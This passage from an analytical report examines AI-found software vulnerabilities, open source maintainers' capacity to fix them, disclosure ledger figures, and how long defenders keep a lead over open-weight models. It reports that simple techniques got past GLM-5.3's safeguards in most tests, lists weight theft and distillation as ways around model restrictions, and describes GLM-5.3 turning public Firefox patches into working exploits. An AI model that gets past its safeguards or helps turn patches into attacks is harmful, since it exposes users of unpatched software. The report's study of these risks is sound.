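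That day he started a paid job on libexpat, for up to six months. His employer is a company working for the City of Munich. The city had found the library on at least 2,700 of its Linux servers and inside a proprietary firewall. It chose the project by looking at what it was running, without needing a global ranking, and any large organisation with a decent inventory could do the same.

Pipping's project had five known unfixed flaws when he started. By his fourth month of paid work it had 13, because 20 new ones had come in and he and his helpers had fixed 12. Without those fixes it would have had 25, so the salary clearly helped. But the backlog was still growing, even though Anthropic had scanned the project and it now had a paid maintainer. If reports and fixes continue at the same rate, the backlog will be around 17 when the money is due to run out.

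In January, an engineer at the security company Echo offered to help fix one of the flaws, which let a small file keep the library busy for far too long. The engineer did most of the work, and three others reviewed it. Pipping writes that waiting for his next round of review was one bottleneck, because he had little spare time until August. In the terms of the invented table, the project had a fixer but was short of a reviewer.

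#### dnsmasq

Dnsmasq runs on billions of devices, including home routers and Android phones, according to Nominet's *How one-man bands keep the internet running*. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, now gives Kelley a grant. Companies used to pay him to add features, and the grant lets him work on security instead, especially on flaws that AI tools have found.

On 11 May Kelley released fixes for six serious flaws in dnsmasq, two of which are on Anthropic's dashboard. Coopersmith's *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation* (2026) forwarded the announcement to a security mailing list. In it, Kelley wrote that he had spent much of the past two months on AI-assisted reports and sorting out duplicates ("so many duplicates!"). *dnsmasq contains several vulnerabilities* (2026), the public warning from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates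 such disclosures, credits four different people with finding the same flaw, one of the six.

Several people spent money or effort finding the same flaw in dnsmasq, and Kelley alone had to read all their reports. By the formula above, a fifth scan would have been worth almost nothing, while someone to sort the reports could have saved Kelley several weeks.

The dashboard's CVE counts may reflect the same difference in capacity. wolfSSL, which a company's engineers maintain, has 13 public CVE records there, while libexpat and dnsmasq have three combined. This is weak evidence, because wolfSSL also has more code and may have had more flaws.

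### Unscanned, or scanned and still unrepaired

An undefended project may never have been scanned with a strong model, in which case its flaws are unknown to its maintainer and perhaps to everyone. Or it may have been scanned, and the flaws are waiting for a human check at the AI company or sitting in the maintainer's inbox. An unscanned project needs a scan, but one that already has a queue of flaws needs people to work through them, because another scan would mostly lengthen the queue.

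Queues are evidently common. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by early November and knew of fixes for 629 of them. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

It is much harder to say which projects are unscanned, because Anthropic hasn't published the list of those it scanned or explained how it ranked the candidates. By May it had scanned over a thousand open source projects, and it said that a large part of the internet and of its own systems depends on them. It also promised to scan any open source package it adopts in future, so the image library would get a scan if Anthropic happened to use it. If Anthropic ranked projects by something like the criticality score, the library would have had little chance of being chosen.

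The Linux Foundation eventually wants to track the 10,000 most critical projects. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, which would make up less than 7% of that list even if all of them were on it. The true coverage is higher by an unknown amount, because other companies also scan projects and some projects may have had clean scans and so received no report.

libxml2 shows how little outsiders can tell. It reads XML, as libexpat does, and governments and commercial products have relied on it for 25 years. Brockmeier (2025) described how little support its users gave it, and how its maintainer at the time responded by refusing to keep reported flaws secret for an agreed period. It isn't among the 48 named projects. It could be one of the other 632, or Anthropic might have scanned it and not yet checked the results, or nobody there may have looked.

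AI companies could settle much of this by publishing the names of the projects they have scanned, without the findings. Researchers could then take the most used libraries in the Harvard census, ask the maintainers of each how many people can publish a release, and check whether one-person projects are missing from the companies' lists more often than others. The names alone would help attackers very little, since they can assume that any important project has been scanned.

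### Who was refused, absent or late

Refusals are hard to find because AI companies don't publish the applications they reject, but delays are better documented. In the spring, Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, accepted an offer of Mythos Preview for the project through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract. After weeks without access, he got a different offer, for someone who already had the model to scan curl and send him a report. Curl is one of the world's best-known projects, so maintainers of less famous ones could hardly expect to do better.

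Europe also got access late. The EU agency ENISA joined Project Glasswing eight weeks after the launch and was the first EU agency to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that selected American and British organisations already had it. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, a think-tank commentary, blames the exclusion on Anthropic's fear of European fines and Washington's declining trust in its allies, but these are an outside commentator's guesses about motives.

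A regional delay matters less for shared code. When Pipping publishes a new version of libexpat, a hospital in Portugal can install it on the same day as a bank in Ohio. The delay matters more for software that only Europeans write or use, and for European organisations that wanted to test their own systems.

Small operators of critical services were mostly absent. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said that AI companies might leave out important organisations unless they decided on access through a public, transparent process. Garg also pointed out that a scan is useful only to an organisation that can check the findings and install patches at scale, and many can't. Opening the programmes to rural telephone and internet companies, for example, would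 do little unless someone else did most of the checking and patching.

### Does staged access leave the most exposed layers undefended?

Critics of staged access often jump from "unpaid maintainers didn't get the model" to "their software is undefended". The argument needs several steps in between:

1. Some of the most exposed software depends on one or a few people with little paid time.
2. Staged access gives the model first to organisations that can pass the checks and run it, so these people get it late or never.
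3. The organisations that have the model don't find and repair the flaws in these people's software for them.
4. Attackers get similar capabilities before anyone else closes the gap.

If all four hold, staged access leaves the most exposed layers undefended.

Premise 1 is close to certain. dnsmasq, libexpat until August, and xz before its backdoor are clear examples, although nobody knows how many more there are.

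Premise 2 was largely true from April to October. Foundations and large companies came first, and Stenberg's experience suggests that even an invitation could bring no result for weeks. The premise is weaker now that an individual maintainer can apply for Anthropic's newest model and expect an answer within days, but it still holds for maintainers who never apply.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Anthropic replies that its partners build software that many other organisations rely on, so a fix in a partner's code also protects people who never had access. For open source, it replies more directly that it scanned the projects itself. Zemlin, of the Linux Foundation, presented Glasswing as a way to keep strong security tools from going only to those with "the cash and the headcount". Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that since May partners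 have also been allowed to share their findings with open source maintainers.

This is a good reply as far as finding goes. Pipping and Kelley didn't need the model to receive Anthropic's findings, and everyone who installs the new versions benefits. The premise is false for Pipping and Kelley and for at least some of the other 678 projects.

This reply is weaker when it comes to repair. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds the missing size check in its own copy of the image library. It can protect itself by fixing that copy the same afternoon, but the water utility gains nothing unless the partner also sends the fix upstream and the programmer releases it. Companies have an advantage here. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for business customers, users fixed more than 2,100 flaws with it. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies fixing their own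 code, whereas open source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

The Atlantic Council argues more broadly that efforts to find flaws will probably fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. libexpat's growing backlog supports this, though the evidence comes from one project over four months.

Premise 4 depends on how long it takes attackers to catch up. Kelley thinks they already have for dnsmasq, because so many well-meaning people had found the same flaws that hostile ones must have found them too. He reports no attacks, but his inference is reasonable, at least for the flaw that four different people reported.

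Even if the exposed layers remain undefended, staged access isn't necessarily to blame. Many of libexpat's new reports came from Mozilla, small security firms and individuals, and many publicly available models can find flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Pipping would probably have received more reports, sooner, while he was still working unpaid, and attackers would have had the model too. Wider access would mainly have helped projects that nobody had scanned, provided that someone with time to fix the flaws was available to run the model.

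The evidence suggests that the programmes reached some of the most exposed projects but mostly gave them findings, when several had a greater need for people to check those findings and make repairs. There isn't enough public information to say whether anyone has examined software like the image library, which has no foundation behind it and isn't well known.

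## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Most of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November still had no known fix. Finding a flaw is the first of about ten jobs, and volunteers often do several of the others.

### One flaw in curl

In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Curl kept the address of a piece of memory it had finished with and later used that memory again by mistake. If someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could in rare cases fill that memory with its own code and make curl run it.

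Stenberg recounts in *Tag Archives* how the project handled the flaw. Tong reported it on 15 September with a test environment that reproduced the attack, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. They rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a memory layout that varies between systems. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and arranged to warn Linux distributions and paying support customers in advance. The fixed version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

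Few projects could do this. Curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Stenberg worked on curl as a hobby for 23 years before it became his full-time job (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). Some of the team sell support to companies that expect secure releases. Even then, users of the flawed version stayed exposed until they installed the new one, and there is no count of how many have.

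### Who does each job, and who is paid

If Anthropic found the missing size check in the image library, the work would be divided roughly like this:

| Stage | Who does it | Paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Anthropic, running a model over the code | Yes |
| Reproduction | An outside security firm, or the programmer if the report comes unchecked | Firm yes, programmer no |
| Duplicate check | The firm, then the programmer, who may have private reports from others | Firm yes, programmer no |
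| Severity | The model, then the firm, then the programmer | Firm yes, programmer no |
| Private report | The firm or Anthropic | Yes |
| Patch | The programmer, perhaps starting from a suggested patch | No |
| Review | The programmer, since she has no colleague | No |
| Release | The programmer | No |
| Packaging | Linux distributions, the developers of the resizing package and the framework, the contractor | Some |
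| Installation | The water utility's IT staff | Yes |

Paid workers do the first and last jobs. The programmer does most of the work in between, and she can't let anyone else handle the release without giving them the kind of power Jia Tan had over xz.

She will soon have less time for it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual 90-day window for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. It may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. The curl team would have met the 30-day deadline for Tong's flaw with one day to spare. If a lone maintainer were away for a month,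 a serious flaw could become public before they returned.

A shorter window leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw first, but publishing the flaw also helps them, and they can act much faster than the people installing updates. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of OpenEMR, open source medical records software, that the security company VulnCheck put online in seven countries. Five flaws in OpenEMR got CVE numbers on 8 November, and attackers were exploiting them on the decoys within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. VulnCheck had left the decoys vulnerable on purpose, so this doesn't show how many real clinics attackers got into. But a clinic that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that time.

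### Anthropic's counts on 2 November

Anthropic publishes counts for most of these stages, up to the patch. Most findings counted as "lost" in the table below are still waiting, since few have been rejected.

| Stage | Findings | Compared with | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Candidates | 83.2% |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Reviewed | 5.8% |
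| Judged valid and reported | 1,862 | Judged valid | 69.0% |
| Reported without that review | 3,225 | Candidates not reviewed | 89.8% |
| All reported, to 680 projects | 5,087 | Candidates | 86.6% |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | All reported | 28.5% |
| Patched | 629 | All reported | 87.6% |

Dividing the 5,087 reports by the 6,009 valid findings doesn't show what share of findings dropped out between review and report, because 3,225 of the reports never went through the review. The firms had confirmed another 4,147 findings that maintainers hadn't received. Anthropic attributes much of the delay in reporting these to limited capacity, though some will be bugs that somebody else had already reported.

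About 28,000 candidate findings, three quarters of the total, were stuck at the first step and had not gone to a firm or a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and pays for that review, so maintainers aren't causing this part of the backlog.

After that, the work moves to people Anthropic doesn't pay. About 63% of the reports reached maintainers without being checked by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. Skipping that check gets reports out faster, but the maintainer then also has to reproduce the flaw and do the first check for duplicates.

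Many of the reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic may not know about every fix, so the 87.6% without a known patch is not a failure rate. In May, Anthropic explained that some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so it uses Claude to look for those patches. It also found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases because it can include only patched flaws.

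### Why a valid finding may never get a fix

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if an outside firm has reproduced it and judged it to be a real bug. The 6,009 therefore include bugs that the maintainer already knew about and others that Anthropic labels "won't fix". A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because it is outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to withstand) or because it is in code that an attacker can't normally reach. If the image library crashed only when a developer turned on an undocumented test setting, a firm could confirm the crash and the programmer could reasonably leave it unfixed.

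The 94.2% rate of valid findings also covers only the 17% of candidates that firms have reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes candidates that look critical or high in severity, so the rate could be quite different for the unreviewed candidates.

The model's judgement is weakest on severity. By May, Anthropic and its firms had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% high or critical. Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

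The scan that curl requested from Anthropic shows how much depends on the definition. By 6 November, the team had published 34 of the 45 reports. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had nine left to assess. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives a final count of five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs, so 91% of the reports identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Of the other four reports, three didn't describe a bug, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. It would be fair for Anthropic to call the scan accurate and for Stenberg to call its severity ratings inflated. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

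### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

A week after Anthropic updated its figures, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, about a third of Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to draw attention to the problem, but its figures come from Anthropic's own records.

Those records are in a ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries:

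| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The first two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports Anthropic counts. VulnCheck and Anthropic therefore agree almost exactly on how many flaws have been reported to maintainers, but disagree on how many have been fixed.

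Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 fixes in the ledger are a subset of the 629 that Anthropic counts. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once it knows of a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The other 412 presumably still have the status "reported" in the ledger. Anthropic hasn't explained why, but it may update that status only when it is ready to publish the details. The ledger's count seems to lag, since it rose by 15 between September and November while Anthropic's own count rose by 208. VulnCheck has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The 629 figure is therefore probably more accurate.

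VulnCheck's reading of the duplicates is also doubtful. It treats them as a sign that Anthropic held findings for so long that other people reported them first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when somebody else had already reported the bug, or when it has retracted or edited the entry, so the 419 withdrawals aren't all mistakes.

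Even under this definition, Anthropic bears some of the blame. Anthropic acknowledges that it had already sent out many of the duplicates as reports, so some maintainers received more than one report of the same bug from it. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but by November it counted 3,225. The drop roughly matches the 1,654 duplicates, so most of the duplicates were probably among the unchecked reports.

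However, as of September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) also describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company Aisle found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

Press reports added some errors. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says the 4,866 reported findings are almost 13% of the 5,276 that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. Poireault also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all candidates, but the correct figure is 0.57%, or 1.7% using Anthropic's count of 629 fixes.

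The fairest measure of how maintainers are coping is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or 12.4%. The percentages above are not good measures of this, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It might be, but we would also expect few attacks if defenders had found and fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck's complaint that unchecked reports shift work onto maintainers is much stronger, and curl's experience supports it.

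### curl, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel

Curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) shows the kind of report that led to this, with an invented function, crash and evidence. The accurate reports that replaced such reports in the spring take longer to handle because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg says each one takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

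The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features that had been waiting for months. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up, but none did.

The reports kept coming after the pause, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes the key maintainers as overloaded and the new policy as a way to survive. He acknowledges that the policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws.

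Yet curl has also gained a great deal from AI. By mid-November 2026, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Over about a year, engineers at Aisle used AI tools to find 35, more than any other person or group has found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports "nothing but positive experiences" with the company and credits it with helping curl fix vulnerabilities faster than ever before. He also praised Tong's report on the September flaw. When people tell him to ignore reports made with AI, he answers that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

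Aisle's engineers checked their findings and wrote several dozen changes to curl's code themselves. Anthropic's November batch arrived in one automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Some of its suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs the team had confirmed were still unfixed, and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg is grateful for the bug reports but may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

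Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security address have risen similarly, from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70 now, according to the project's executive director, Caswell (2026), in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Caswell considers the increase in discoveries positive in many respects. But of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, only 43 led to a CVE record. The rest still needed an expert, and sometimes took longer, because it is often harder to prove that nobody can exploit a bug than that somebody can. If 70 reports a month kept arriving and one in ten was a vulnerability, OpenSSL would have to read and answer about 750 a year that weren't.

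For the Linux kernel, the main complaint is duplicate reports. In May, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the kernel's founder, Linus Torvalds, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Private reporting makes this worse, since researchers can't see what others have already sent. Akrites, a shared repair team, estimated that 30% of its first few thousand reports were duplicates.

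Some maintainers evidently want more findings, and sooner. By May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them, and curl volunteered for its November scan. A maintainer who knows the code may judge in minutes a rough finding that would take an outside firm a day. Curl and OpenSSL have paid staff and are unusually well known, so their experience may not be typical. A volunteer with a neglected library would probably receive fewer reports, but could struggle more with ten than OpenSSL does with 70.

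### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Those 271 fixes are equal to 43% of all the patches Anthropic had counted across open source by November. When Anthropic announced the Firefox result in May, it estimated that it had reported 530 high- and critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%).

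Firefox is open source too, so openness alone doesn't explain why other projects are slower. Mozilla employs people who can check a finding, write the patch, review it and publish a release. They don't have to write a report for a stranger, wait for a reply or agree on a deadline. Most copies of Firefox also install updates automatically.

The comparison makes Mozilla look somewhat better than it should. Its count of 271 includes only flaws it decided to fix, and there is no figure for the candidates it rejected. Anthropic's reports include thousands that nobody had checked. Mozilla may also be unusual among companies. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and Glasswing's partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic's announcement gave no total for those the partners had fixed.

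### What extra findings do when capacity is fixed

Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes.

The same imbalance can reduce the number of fixes. Suppose the image library's author has eight hours a week for security. Each report takes her an hour to assess, half the reports need a fix, and each fix takes three hours. She assesses every report before she starts on any fixes.

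| Reports per week | Hours assessing | Fixes needed | Fixes made | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The maintainer fixes more flaws as reports increase, up to about three a week. Beyond that, each new report takes an hour away from repairs, and at eight a week she fixes nothing. The hours in this example are invented, and a real maintainer would stop reading reports long before they reached eight a week, as curl did in July. But she can't safely ignore them, because the finder may publish the flaws when the deadline passes.

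Extra findings can still help a maintainer with no spare hours if they include a worse flaw than those she is already fixing. Tong's report was worth rearranging a release for, even though curl had plenty of other flaws to fix. But she needs to be able to tell quickly which report matters most. When a model rates nine out of ten flaws as high or critical, she has to read nearly all of the reports to find out.

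Finders can also reduce the hours that each report takes. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that double-checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half. These projects may have been easier to deal with or had longer to respond, so the checking may not explain the whole difference in fix rates. A finder who wants a busy project to fix more flaws should probably send fewer reports at a time, starting with the most serious flaws, and include a tested patch with each one.

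## How long the defenders' head start lasts

Repairing a flaw and getting the fix installed can take months, so restricting a model helps only if attackers don't catch up first. The defenders' head start is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' use of a similar one. For Claude Mythos Preview it began on 7 April 2026, when the first Glasswing partners got access. Ee and Kraprayoon compare such a period to a pandemic lockdown, which provides time but not a cure. But restricting a model also keeps useful tools from other defenders and makes it harder for outsiders to check what the company says about it.

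### What ends a head start

A rival company can release a similar model. On 23 June, eleven weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. This result ended Anthropic's lead but not necessarily the defenders', because OpenAI also vets users of its cyber models.

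Open-weight models are harder to contain. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws through practice. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also staged access, but gave selected security partners a head start of only two weeks, while it held back the weights to strengthen the model's safeguards.

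In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" without meaningful protection against misuse. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had predicted this outcome, but results on one public benchmark support its comparison of the two models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of known flaws, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives Mythos Preview's score as 83.1%.

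Attackers could also steal a restricted model's weights, or copy much of its skill through distillation (training another model on its answers). In its April plan, OpenAI listed theft, leaks and distillation among the risks, and Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation extremely hard to stop. A theft could end the head start in a day, and defenders might not find out.

Finally, attackers can work out a flaw from the patch that fixes it, which ends the head start on that flaw even if they never get a better model.

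### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag by finding the older closed model that each new open-weight model matches. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The American testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI measured the next version, GLM-5.3. The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers a Chinese model whose weights came out in November.

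| Open-weight model | Tested on | Matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks, by AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks, by AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's index, by Barry | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new simulated networks, by AISI | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the release of its weights |

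AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. If Barry counts back from August, GLM-5.3 only matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. That conflicts with Anthropic's view that models as good as Mythos Preview had arrived by September. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference.

The length of the head start also depends on whether an attacker needs a model to succeed once or reliably. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. By late July, Kimi K3 had done it too, in one attempt out of ten. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test of building exploits, K3 never gained full control of the target program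 in 41 tasks, while those models did so in about 20. An attacker who can make many attempts may therefore catch up months before one who needs each attempt to work.

Attempts are also getting cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. These networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder, but AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

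Defenders get a new head start each time a lab releases a stronger closed model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one will match it between January and April 2027.

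### What the Aisle test gave the models

Some critics doubt that Glasswing gave defenders much of a head start. They like to cite tests by the security company Aisle, which tried small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort explains that Aisle took a single function containing a 17-year-old flaw from the FreeBSD operating system. Aisle told eight models that the function handled login data from the network and that the sender supplied one of the lengths, then asked them to assess the function's security. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

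A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One small model identified the whole problem and another came close, but a third labeled the code robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the eight models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code. Aisle then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only one model was right every time. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed the original test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is, by itself, weak evidence that the models can tell vulnerable code from corrected code.

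Recognising a flaw in a chosen excerpt is easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because whoever chose the excerpt has already done most of the searching. Aisle's hints about the login data also pointed towards the mistake. Suppose a model checks a program with 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed. If it always spots the flawed one but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will produce about 500 false alarms. The test avoided this problem by showing the models only the flawed function.

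Fort acknowledges that the test didn't involve searching a whole codebase. R Street nonetheless cites it as evidence that attackers already have tools comparable to the best closed models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often cited the test as evidence for far more than Aisle had claimed.

Aisle later tried the harder task of finding the FreeBSD flaw with no hint about where to look. *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models found it, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Aisle has an interest in this result because it sells AI security tools and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. But its record supports the argument. Between mid-2025 and April 2026, it used a range of models to find more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects.

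A skilled criminal group could presumably have built something similar, so defenders probably had only a short head start over expert teams in finding flaws, and a longer one over everyone else. The head start was also longer for building exploits, where Fort agrees that Mythos Preview solved a problem with an approach that none of the small models produced.

### From patch to exploit

Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends the finished update to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that gap. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public at the time. It built a working attack on all six for about $1,000 each, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web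 page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

The $1,000 leaves out the cost of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about another $100,000 of spending. The experiment shows that an attacker no longer needs a restricted model to try turning a patch into an attack, but it doesn't prove that every patch leads to one within two days.

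Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders, because Mozilla ships updates every week and most copies install them automatically. When the image library's author publishes her fix, attackers can read it that day, while the water utility has to wait for the resizing package, the framework and the billing portal to adopt it. PyPI's advice to ignore releases less than three days old protects users from takeovers, but that delay alone would leave them exposed for longer than GLM-5.3 needed.

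Slow assignment of CVE numbers adds to the delay. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, says that getting a number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He publishes his fixes without waiting for the number, but a security team that searches for CVE records may not notice that it needs the new version.

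A major project can take weeks to patch reported flaws, as PHP did with those behind October's website outages. The security company Wiz reported them on 24 August, and PHP acknowledged the reports four weeks later, according to a timeline reproduced in Willison (2026). PHP released the patched versions on 21 October, 58 days after the report, and working examples of the attack were spreading the same day.

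### Madhavapeddy's case against long embargoes

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, a period in which the people fixing a flaw keep it secret. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that AI is making embargoes unworkable for open source. He describes an OCaml project whose developers found a flaw and shared a patch for discussion. They would normally discuss a patch for a few days and publish a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after they shared this one, a website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw.

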